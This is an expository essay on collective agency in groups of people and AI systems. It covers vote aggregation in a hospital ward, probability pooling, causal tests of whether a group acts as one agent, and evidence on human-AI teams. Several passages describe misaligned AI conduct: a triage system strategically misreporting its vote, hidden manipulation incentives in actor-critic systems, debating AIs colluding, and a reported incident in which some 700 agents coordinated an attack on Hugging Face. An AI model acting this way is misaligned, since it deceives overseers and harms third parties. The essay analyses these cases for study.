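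If members vote only on the conclusion, the doctor has no incentive to lie. But when the patient's daughter asks why he is still in hospital, the ward can't give her a reason that most of its members accept, since most think he is stable and most think he has care at home. To give a reason, the ward must overrule the majority on one of these two premises, and the vote on discharge doesn't settle which.

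Letting one member decide breaks anonymity, but it guarantees consistency because the ward adopts that member's consistent set of judgments. List and Pettit think a milder version is more realistic, in which the doctor steps in only when the votes conflict and other members can appeal. Boards of directors have roughly this role in companies.

Two other methods keep the votes equal. One is for the members to talk until their views line up. With an odd number of voters, majority voting gives consistent judgments if the voters can be arranged in a row so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The group then adopts the judgments of the voter in the middle. The nurse, the doctor and the AI system can't be arranged this way. If the daughter rang to confirm that she had the week off and the doctor changed her mind about care at home,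 they could be, and the patient would leave.

The other option is to accept a proposition only when a very large majority supports it. With three questions, the ward could guarantee consistency by requiring more than two thirds of the votes, which with three voters means all of them. It would then have no view on whether the patient was stable, had care at home or should be discharged. He would stay in hospital by default, so the rule favours anyone who wants no change.

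### When a voter is an AI system

The theorem applies whether the voters are people or AI systems, and the hospital cannot avoid it by taking away the AI system's vote. The nurse and the doctor agree that the patient is stable but disagree about care at home and about discharge, so the votes on those two questions are tied. A tie-break that keeps him in the hospital would treat "discharge" and "don't discharge" differently, which violates systematicity.

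But the AI system does weaken the case for anonymity. Equal votes are appealing largely because they are fair to people, and the hospital arguably doesn't owe its triage software an equal say. Software is also easy to copy. If the hospital connected two more triage systems from the same supplier, the machines would have three votes out of five and would outvote the nurse and the doctor whenever the machines agreed.

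Groups usually add voters to improve accuracy. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows that when voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Three independent systems that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and all three are wrong together 0.8% of the time. Three identical copies give the same answer, so their majority is still right only 80% of the time, and all three are wrong together the other 20%.

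Real AI systems fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time in one data set and 60% in another, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models shared more errors, so buying better systems may not make them more independent. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the overlap among current ones may differ. A second AI vote can still reduce the nurse's influence without adding much information.

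The number of dissenters is also informative, and the ward discards it when it reports a single answer. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how an ideal panel would vote and how often its majority would be right. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. A nurse is therefore right to trust a narrow result less. But a split doesn't mean the panel has failed. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers vote on each side in about 61% of cases.

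Discussion may help machines as well as people. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tested three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on estimation, expert evaluation, forecasting and the detection of hidden malicious behaviour. Discussion before answering improved the models' collective judgment more than aggregation alone did, provided that they came from different families. This supports the convergence route only in part, because voters can become more accurate without their judgments aligning in the way the route requires. The ward's question is also partly about values, since whether an exhausted daughter counts as adequate care depends on what the hospital thinks it owes her. For such questions, Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) concludes that language models can support human reasoning but that current evidence doesn't justify treating them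 as deliberators in their own right.

Dietrich and List note that people may pass up a chance to manipulate a vote by misreporting their judgments, depending on how much they know about the others' judgments and how much they care about being truthful. A triage system that reads every entry as it arrives can have the nurse's and the doctor's votes before it casts its own. The hospital could remove that advantage by making the system vote first.

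An AI system may also combine the votes. In group recommendation, where a language model picks one option for several people, *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three models the same preferences without naming a rule for combining them. In one experiment, the choices matched one of the two rules under study 95.5% of the time for GPT, 59.2% for Qwen and 43.9% for Claude. When the researchers named either rule, all three models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. A hospital that doesn't specify a rule therefore leaves that choice to the model it uses.

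### Pooling probabilities

A yes-or-no vote does not record how sure each member is, and List and Pettit deliberately set degrees of confidence aside. Suppose instead that each member gives every possible outcome a probability. Two standard formulas combine these probabilities into one distribution P. Each member i has a weight βᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o.

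- **Linear pooling** takes the weighted average: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o).
- **Logarithmic pooling** raises each probability to the power of its member's weight, multiplies the results, and divides by a constant Z so that the total is 1: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z.

Linear pooling removes the ward's contradiction. If all three voters are certain of their answers and have equal weight, the pool gives each voter's picture of the situation a probability of one third. The probability that the patient is stable is then two thirds, as is the probability that he has care at home, but the probability of both is one third. The ward can keep him in bed because the chance that both conditions hold is too low, and can give his daughter that reason. The contradiction returns only if the ward treats every probability above one half as a "yes".

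Logarithmic pooling fails in the same case. For each possible situation, at least one member gives a probability of zero, so every product is zero and the products can't be rescaled to sum to one. In general, any member with positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero.

A probability close to zero has nearly the same effect. Suppose the nurse gives a 90% chance to going home and 5% each to moving to a rehabilitation unit and staying put. The AI system, misled by a faulty sensor, gives going home a 0.01% chance and splits the rest equally. With equal weights, linear pooling gives going home a 45% chance, while logarithmic pooling gives it about 3%. The veto protects a member with a strong objection, but it also gives great influence to a member that is faulty or dishonest.

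### When every member benefits

One might hope that every member of a mixed collective does better inside it than alone. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) formalizes this hope. The paper treats the parts of a neural network as small agents that combine into a larger one, but the algebra applies to any set of probability distributions.

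Their results depend on what they count as a benefit. Each member scores an outcome by the logarithm of the probability that it gave to that outcome, so likely outcomes score higher. The member's gain is its average score when outcomes follow the pooled distribution, minus its average score when they follow its own:

gainᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

Under this formula, a member gains when the pool favours outcomes the member already thought likely, whether or not they happen. This benefits the member only if members want what they predict. Lee and colleagues take that assumption from active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about the observations they expect. They add that training a language model rewards it for giving high probability to the text it sees. The assumption suits people less well, since a nurse who expects a relapse doesn't want one. For the ward,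 the probabilities are better read as aims, such as how often a member would send patients like this one home.

Under linear pooling, the members can never all gain. The proof uses two quantities. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a distribution is. Divergence, written KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The gain then becomes

gainᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

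The weighted average of all the members' gains equals their average entropy, minus the pool's entropy, minus the average divergence. A mixture of different distributions always has higher entropy than its components have on average, so the first two terms sum to less than zero. Subtracting the divergences can only lower the total. The average gain is therefore negative, and at least one member must lose. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to drawing a member at random and letting that member dictate the result, which is bad for anyone whose aims differ sharply from the dictator's.

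Logarithmic pooling also fails when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose the choice is between home and hospital, and the nurse would send 80% of such patients home and the doctor 60%. With equal weights, the pooled figure is 71%. The doctor gains 0.045 because the pool leans further towards the outcome she already favours, but the nurse loses 0.125. This happens whenever members disagree, because the logarithm of the pool's odds is a weighted average of the members' log odds. The pool is therefore always more moderate than the most lopsided member's view, and that member loses.

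A third outcome makes unanimous gains possible. Let the outcomes be going home, moving to a rehabilitation unit and staying on the ward.

| | Home | Rehabilitation | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| AI system | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.902 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The nurse's expected score, in natural logarithms, rises from −0.3924 to −0.3911, a gain of about 0.001. By symmetry, the AI system gains the same amount. Compared with the nurse's own distribution, the pool moves about 0.0018 of probability from rehabilitation to home, which she likes, raising her score by 0.0049. It also moves about 0.0091 from rehabilitation to staying, which she dislikes, lowering her score by 0.0037. Linear pooling would have left the probability of home at exactly 0.90 and lowered each member's score by 0.004.

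Stronger disagreement reverses the result. If the nurse's figures are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the AI system's are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the logarithmic pool is about (0.634, 0.183, 0.183). Both members still gain from the shift towards home, but each loses more from the larger shift towards the outcome they like least, for a net loss of about 0.068 each. Changing the weights doesn't help, because giving one member more weight makes the other lose more. Lee and colleagues prove that groups of any size can contain members as incompatible as these.

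So it is possible in principle for every member to benefit, but a ward can't count on it. Lee and colleagues also show that an agent that joins a larger one can gain while one of its own parts loses. If the ward pooled its aims with those of the rest of the hospital, the ward as a whole might benefit while the nurse ended up worse off.

Even a real gain on this score is weak evidence of a participant's own agency. Suppose the record system pools everyone's figures overnight and shows the staff only the result. The nurse in the first example would still gain her 0.001 without seeing the AI system's figures, knowing the weights or being able to opt out. She might also have hardly any influence. The result for three or more outcomes holds for any weights that don't give everything to one member, so with suitable aims, a nurse with a hundredth of the total weight can still count as benefiting.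 In the second example, the nurse's loss of 0.068 would disappear if she came to share the AI system's aims, whether the system had persuaded her with good reasons or worn her down.

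## Testing from behaviour whether a system acts as one agent

A pooling formula can give the ward one set of aims on paper, but its staff and machines may not act on them. To find out, an observer has to compare what the ward does with what a single agent would do. Dennett's intentional stance is a way to make that comparison. It is one of three stances he describes for predicting how a thing will behave. Taking the physical stance, an observer would work out the delivery robot's path from its motors, its battery and the floor. Taking the design stance, they would consult its route-planning software. Taking the intentional stance, they would say that the robot wants to reach bed six and knows the corridor is blocked, so it will go round by the lift.

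### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Kulveit applies the intentional stance to systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its members as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. He says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from a set of agents who happen to be together, so in practice he relies on Dennett's test.

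He thinks the missing piece is mathematics. People understood conflict and cooperation informally, through warfare, gambling and board games, before game theory gave those subjects a common language. Kulveit wants a similar advance for agents made of agents, and sets three requirements:

- **The same type at every level.** A theory in which agents vote and produce a "contract" fails, because a contract isn't an agent and can't go on to join a larger one.
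- **Enough range for real situations.** The theory must be able to describe conflicts between levels, including a superagent that gains agency at its members' expense.
- **Intentions.** The objects in the theory must have something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

Kulveit sees some promise in active inference because it is an attempt to express everything as a belief. A goal becomes a "fixed prior", a prediction that the system never revises and so has to make true by acting. The ward's target of two free beds could work this way. But the mathematics is unfinished, and Kulveit compared it to 1920s physics in his conversation with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024).

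One reader of Kulveit's post argued that a single formalism may be the wrong aim, because economists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of a complex system and combine many tools to understand the whole. The same reader asked whether the aims of whoever is at the top matter most. Kulveit answered that the higher level need not be the more powerful one, since a university's tea appreciation society is a superagent but a weak one.

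Another objection was that the parts of a mind, or of an AI system, have different tendencies without being agents. *Notes on Compositional Agency* interprets the AI researcher Richard Ngo as suggesting that a part is a subagent only if it understands its situation in the wider world and responds strategically. The ward's nurse would qualify and its robot probably wouldn't. A further reply was that game theory usually assumes a fixed set of players, while real collectives form and dissolve all the time.

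One reader proposed that a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each could have a good reason. For example, a player might want to match the other player but believe that he will pick the opposite of whichever side she chooses. But together they have made all four results equally likely. Whatever the pair wanted, it could have done at least as well by choosing its favourite result, so by this test the players show intent individually but not as a pair.

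### What counts as responding to a goal

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond, turns the intentional stance into a general mathematical test. A group counts as an agent if treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts that behaviour correctly. The members don't need to share intentions or think about one another.

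The test starts with a causal game, a diagram that shows which decisions and chance events affect which others. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. The mechanism for a decision is a policy, which specifies what the decision-maker would do for each possible observation. One mechanism can depend on others. If the hospital replaced the triage software with a less reliable version, the nurse might stop following its list.

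A utility function gives every outcome a score. A decision-maker responds rationally to a utility function if, for every setting of the other mechanisms, she adopts a policy that meets the chosen standard of rationality. Under the main standard, "best response", a policy must have the highest expected utility given what everyone else is doing.

This definition alone is far too broad. Even a drip stand responds rationally to a utility function that scores every outcome the same, because no policy is then better than any other. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that responds differently to the same observation under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

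A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room is cold follows a fixed policy. It would be a non-trivial agent if an electrician swapped the wires so that the "heating" switch cooled the room, and the thermostat learned to leave the switch off. The ward's habit of rescoring patients when beds run short is also a fixed policy, because nothing in the rules would stop the rescoring if it began to slow discharges. By this standard, the case for calling the ward an agent depends on the people who would notice and adapt, whether nurses on duty or managers who can rewrite the rules.

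### Changing the parts

The next step is to compare a detailed model of the members with a simple model that contains one agent. The simple model is an abstraction if it gives the same answers as the detailed one about what happens when something changes. To check this, the observer needs three translations:

- which variables in the detailed model correspond to each variable in the simple one
- how the values of the detailed variables translate into values of the simple ones
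- how a change to the members' mechanisms, written y, translates into a change to the simple model, written ω(y)

The simple model passes if, for every change y that the translation covers,

P(translated outcome after y, detailed model) = P(outcome after ω(y), simple model)

The covered changes include making no change at all, so the simple model must also describe ordinary behaviour correctly.

Suppose an observer thinks the ward acts like one agent that weighs free beds against the risk of relapse. The hospital then trains the nurse and the doctor to take relapse more seriously. The observer can treat this as a single change in how much weight the ward gives relapse, and predict how many more patients it will keep in. She can also work out how the nurse, the doctor and the triage system will each respond, and add up the results. For the ward to count as one agent, the two predictions have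 to agree, both for this change and for others. One match is weak evidence, since an observer can nearly always find some goal that fits a single result.

Sharing a goal isn't enough to pass the test. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the Hi-Lo game between the nurse and the robot. In that game, meeting at either cupboard is stable if each makes a best response to the other, but a single agent controlling both would always choose A, the better cupboard. The detailed model therefore has two solutions and the simple one has only one, so the pair fails.

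The pair passes under a different standard of rationality, in which each agent chooses as if moving first and expects the other to adapt, because both then go to A. The abstraction fails under the earlier standard because, as Gold and Sugden point out, a shared payoff doesn't by itself give an individual reasoner a reason to choose A. Whether a group passes therefore depends on how its members reason, which an observer may not know.

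### An agent whose parts want something else

The test can also find a goal that none of the parts has. Actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning, combine an actor that chooses actions with a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The chosen action leads to a new state of the world and then to a reward. The actor's goal is to get the highest prediction, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. Neither has the goal of maximising the reward itself.

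A numerical example shows why the actor and critic together behave like a single agent seeking reward. Suppose each action can lead to a "poor" state with a 20% chance of reward or a "good" state with a 90% chance. The first action leads to the good state 30% of the time and the second action 60% of the time. An accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 for the first action and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62 for the second, so the actor picks the second. If an engineer swaps the two states' chances of reward, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to the first action.

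Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the rewards and of the actions' effects. The proof solves a puzzle from earlier work. Under a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have an incentive to manipulate the state of the world, but the whole system clearly does. A safety inspector who checked the two components separately could miss that incentive.

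The result assumes the critic's predictions are exactly right. If the critic were slow to learn about the swapped rewards, the actor would keep choosing the second action and the single-agent model would be wrong. The single-agent model also leaves out the critic, so it can't predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic.

### When the parts never adapt

The same mathematics can sometimes show that a group is not an agent. A member has an independent mechanism if no change elsewhere in the system would alter its policy. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if every member involved in the group's decision has an independent mechanism, the group can't be a non-trivial agent. The members' policies then never change, so the group's behaviour after a given observation never changes either. An accurate simple model has to reproduce that constant behaviour, but a non-trivial agent's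 behaviour would have to vary.

The proof assumes that every change someone could make to the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one. It also assumes that the simple model distinguishes between any observations the members can tell apart.

This second assumption matters because a fixed policy can look adaptive if the model merges situations that the policy treats differently. Suppose that, during shortages, the ward always prompts the staff if one bed is free and cancels admissions if none is. A model that records only "short of beds" merges the two situations. If no beds are free in 20% of shortages one month and 80% the next, the ward will seem to have changed its policy from mostly prompting to mostly cancelling, although its rule is the same.

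The proposition would apply to a ward run entirely by a triage system, a robot and a record system that never updated their policies. It doesn't apply to the real ward because the nurse and the doctor adapt, and even one adaptive member would be enough to make it inapplicable. That doesn't make the ward an agent, because the proposition can only rule agency out.

### Countries as single agents

Most real groups will fit a single-agent model only approximately, so it helps to measure how well they fit. Jørgensen and colleagues did this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. Each citizen gained from her own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffered from the world's total. The researchers reduced citizens' desire for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels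 by treating each country as one agent.

They gave country c the utility function

U = A·q − B·q² − D·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. A measures the benefit of polluting, B how quickly that benefit tails off, and D the harm from the total. Each country may have its own values of A, B and D.

The countries are in equilibrium when none can do better by changing its own pollution alone. If a country adds a little pollution, the world total rises by the same amount, so its utility changes at the rate A − 2Bq − 2DQ. At the country's best choice this rate is zero, which gives

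q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

Adding up this equation over all countries gives Q on the left, and Q again on the right. Solving for Q gives

Q = ½·Σ(A/B) ÷ (1 + Σ(D/B))

where Σ means the sum over all countries. For two identical countries with A = 8, B = 1 and D = 1, the total is ½ × 16 ÷ (1 + 2) = 8/3. Each country pollutes 4 − 8/3 = 4/3.

The formula also predicts what happens after a change. If a campaign lowers the first country's A to 6, the total falls to ½ × 14 ÷ 3 = 7/3. The first country's pollution drops from 4/3 to 2/3, while the second's rises from 4/3 to 5/3, because extra pollution does less harm when the total is lower. If the citizens' actual votes produced these numbers, and kept matching the formula after other changes, it would be accurate to treat the countries as agents.

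In the simulation, a neural network learned how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in each country's ratio A/B. It trained on 1,000 sets of changes, and the researchers tested it on 500 others. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any change. The countries used one of three voting rules:

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves:** citizens report their preferences, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make it in each one's interest to report honestly.
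- **Median voting:** the country adopts the middle vote.
- **Random dictator:** the country draws one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences.

| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

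The three figures are not equally informative. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the researchers had chosen for countries, so the single-agent model was bound to be right. The remaining error comes from estimating that function with a neural network. The median result is more informative because it was not guaranteed in advance.

For the random dictator rule, the researchers had to estimate D/B differently, by averaging the citizens' own ratios, to give the model a better chance. The model still failed, because nobody can predict before the draw whose preferences will win. Once the draw is over, the country behaves exactly like an agent with the dictator's utility function, but it has no single goal that lasts from one draw to the next.

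### A predictable whole and its members' influence

The simulation measured only how well the countries' behaviour fitted the single-agent model, but the voting rules show who shapes that behaviour. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, every citizen's preferences count towards the country's goal, and stronger preferences count for more. Under median voting, a citizen far from the middle can change her vote without changing the result. If five citizens vote for pollution levels of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, the country chooses 3, and it would still choose 3 if the citizen who voted for 9 voted for 5 instead.

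A permanent dictator would make the country just as perfect an agent as Vickrey-Clarke-Groves does, but would leave everyone else without influence. A random dictator gives each citizen the same chance of deciding everything, but doesn't give the country a stable goal. So a designer who wants a collective to act coherently can choose among rules that treat its members very differently. If the doctor decided every discharge on the ward, the ward's behaviour could be easy to predict from one set of aims, but that wouldn't show that the nurse or the patient had any part in choosing those aims.

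The test is therefore a poor way to judge which rule is best for participants. It also doesn't show that Vickrey-Clarke-Groves is practical. Jørgensen and colleagues call that rule unrealistic and use it mainly because they can calculate the correct answer.

### How much a pass proves

A group can pass the test without cooperating. The two countries in the worked example would pass as one agent, even though each looks after only itself. Because both give worldwide harm the same weight, their choices match those of an imaginary planner who adds up both countries' benefits but counts the worldwide harm only once. The planner's best total is 8/3 and falls to 7/3 when A falls to 6 in the first country, just as the real total does. If the planner counted the harm to both countries, the best total before the change in A would be 1.6. The single-agent model predicts the pair's behaviour perfectly,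 but it attributes to them a goal that neither country has and that serves both badly.

The choice of model also matters. The essay *a phylogeny of agents* describes a hypothetical, fully automated firm made up of many AI systems, which an observer could model as a market, a system that predicts its inputs, or a single utility maximiser. It argues that the firm could count as aligned with human aims under one description and misaligned under another. Comparing predictions can rule out descriptions that predict badly, but several may remain.

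The evidence so far is also narrow. The five countries are simulated, their citizens have simple utility functions that the researchers wrote, and nobody in the model misunderstands the vote or forgets to take part. The method describes groups that have settled into an equilibrium, so it would miss groups whose members keep adjusting to one another in cycles. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying it to groups of language models, for example to check that two AI systems debating before a human judge aren't secretly working together. They haven't tried this or tested a group that mixes people and AI.

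### Classifying an unplanned collective

A real case shows what such a test would need. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work independently began communicating, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

An investigator would first have to decide which agents to treat as the collective, since the verdict could differ between all 1,200, the 700 who took part and some smaller core. The translation between the detailed and simple models would also have to allow for agents joining and leaving. She would then need to state a goal for the collective before looking at the results, and to compare that explanation with a rival one, such as each agent pursuing its own assigned task and using the others' help when convenient.

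The test concerns what the group would have done under other conditions, so records of what happened would not be enough. The investigator would have to rerun the agents in a sealed environment with some of their goals or information changed, and check whether the group's behaviour shifted as the single-agent model predicted. If most of the agents carried on as before, calling them a "collective" would describe how they communicated but not a shared direction.

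Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the group was more than a statistical aggregate, because conventions the agents had created began to constrain them. But he thinks it fell short of a corporate agent, because its membership kept changing and it had no unified procedure for making decisions. A behavioural test could give a different result. A school of fish has no such procedure either, yet *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* mentions a school avoiding a predator as an example of a group that people might intuitively call an agent.

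Even a clear pass would not settle who should be held responsible for the attack. A model can predict a group's behaviour even if the group didn't understand what it was doing or couldn't be held to account. Grinbaum argues that responsibility belongs to human practices of judging and resolving conflicts, and doesn't appear automatically once a system becomes complex enough. He warns that when people describe the collective as the main actor, those who designed, deployed and supervised the agents may face less scrutiny.

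## What groups of people and AI achieve together

A collective can behave like a single agent and still do badly. In the worked example, treating the two polluting countries as one planner predicted their behavior perfectly, yet both would have been better off with less pollution. Whether a group of people and AI does good work therefore has to be tested separately, and the result depends heavily on what researchers compare the group with.

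### Better than its best member

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) say that a mixed group shows "human augmentation" if it does better than the people would alone, and "human-AI synergy" only if it also does better than the AI would alone.

Suppose the nurse and the triage system each judge whether 100 patients can safely go home, and later events show which judgments were right. The nurse is right about 80 patients and the system about 85, but they aren't always wrong about the same patients.

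| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse right | 70 | 10 |
| Nurse wrong | 15 | 5 |

Their errors are partly independent. If the errors were fully independent, both would be wrong about three patients instead of five. The two disagree about 25 patients, and combining their judgments can help only with those. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would be right about 95 patients.

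If the nurse makes the final decision but always defers to the system, the pair gets 85 right, the same as the system alone. If she overrules it in ten of the 25 disagreements, chosen at random, she will on average be right in four of those ten and in nine of the other fifteen, for a total of 83. To beat the system, she has to pick the right answer in more than 15 of the 25. If eight of her ten overrulings are correct, the pair gets 91.

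The nurse who overrules at random still beats both her own score of 80 and the members' average of 82.5, but the hospital would get better decisions without her. Beating the average is a weak result because almost any procedure can do it. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would match the average, and always copying the better member would exceed it.

Beating the person alone is a more useful standard than that. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety sometimes rules out full automation. If the hospital isn't allowed to let software discharge patients, its alternative to the pair is the nurse alone, and 83 is an improvement.

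Vaccaro and colleagues discuss experiments with the same design in which people advised by an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was again right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect the results differed because people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it.

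### The record before and after generative AI

The 2024 paper pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that did not generate text or images. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. However, the combinations scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

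When people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combinations did better by 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that people can hand to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

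Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

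So the pattern held despite the change in technology. Combinations of people and AI that divided the work did better on both standards, which fits the explanation from 2024. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the earlier analysis found no reliable effect. Both findings are correlations across very different studies, and nobody has shown that dividing the work caused the improvement.

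The 2026 figures also have an unusual weakness, because AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system from another developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. Removing outlying experiments shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the systems it covers are probably older than those now in use.

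Stronger AI will not necessarily close the gap, because it raises the standard for synergy. Suppose the triage system improves until it is right about 95 patients, and the nurse, still right about 80, is right about two of the five it gets wrong. They now disagree about 19 patients, and the system is right about 17 of them. To do better than the system alone, she has to choose the right answer in more than 89% of those cases, up from 60% before, and even perfect choices would correct only two errors.

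### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Most experiments in these analyses pair one person with one AI system. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) also tested teams in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a study at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 826 employees took part in one-day online workshops, and the published analysis covers 791 of them. An earlier version of the paper reported 776.

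The researchers randomly assigned employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, like the company's early product teams. Participants worked on real problems from their own business units, and the best proposals would go to the units' leaders. Those with AI had an hour's training in using it. Expert judges scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how.

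| Who worked on the proposal | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations | Share in the overall top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. When people used AI, adding a second person barely improved the average quality of their work. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by about 0.15, which could be due to chance.

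Pairs with AI have the highest figure in the last column, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that teamwork and AI together are especially good at producing exceptional ideas. This evidence is tentative because, although pairs with AI reached the top tenth reliably more often than people working alone without it, their lead over the other two groups was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

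AI seems to have replaced some of what a colleague contributes. When working alone without AI, researchers proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. The higher scores with AI seem to reflect better ideas and not just more polished writing. People with AI wrote more than twice as much, but among proposals written without AI, longer ones did not score higher. Participants also listed five ideas before developing a proposal, and the lists made with AI were already better.

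The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it can show that AI helped people but not that people improved on what the AI could do by itself. If GPT-4 could have written equally good proposals from the same brief, the 0.37 would reflect only GPT-4's work. Adding AI also doesn't always help a team. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a 2025 laboratory study, also led by Dell'Acqua, in which teams did worse overall because trust fell and coordination broke down, even though the AI was better than people at the task.

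### Connections, errors and messages

Results vary so much partly because groups differ in who shares what with whom. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* brings together research on networks of people and networks of AI agents. Densely connected groups do best on easy problems because a good answer soon reaches everyone. Sparser groups do better on hard problems with many mediocre answers that look good at first, because their members explore separately for longer.

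Suppose ten wards are each looking for ways to reduce infections. If every ward sees every result at once, all ten may copy the first modest improvement and stop looking. If each sees only its two neighbours' results, a distant ward has time to find something better. A central AI system could collect all ten results and circulate the best within seconds, which would help with an easy problem but could end the search too early on a hard one. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* predicts this effect from studies of separate human and AI networks, and researchers have yet to test much of it in mixed networks.

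A few well-placed artificial members can help people coordinate. In an experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2017), bots that added some randomness to their choices sped up coordination in networks of people. According to the chapter, this benefit will probably reverse as the share of AI grows, because people in the minority lose trust and a shared understanding of the work.

Robots can also affect how the human members treat one another. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites an experiment with human-robot teams by Traeger and colleagues (2020), in which socially expressive robots improved conversation among the people, though a team that talks well may still do its task badly. Driving aids also affected reciprocity, another form of cooperation, between people remotely driving robotic vehicles.

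In a mixed group, AI agents can exchange messages almost instantly, while a person needs time to read, interpret and check them. Suppose the nurse can properly check 30 recommendations an hour and each AI agent sends her 12. She can check all of them with two agents, half with five and a quarter with ten. A mathematical result about networks shows that a group cannot compute a shared answer faster than its tightest bottleneck allows. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* conjectures that in mixed groups this bottleneck will usually be the link between people and AI.

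AI agents can drop much of what they send one another with little loss, but people and AI misunderstand each other more easily, so they benefit more from explicit detail and frequent checks. A hospital that cut every repeated message to save its nurses time might remove one that would have exposed an error.

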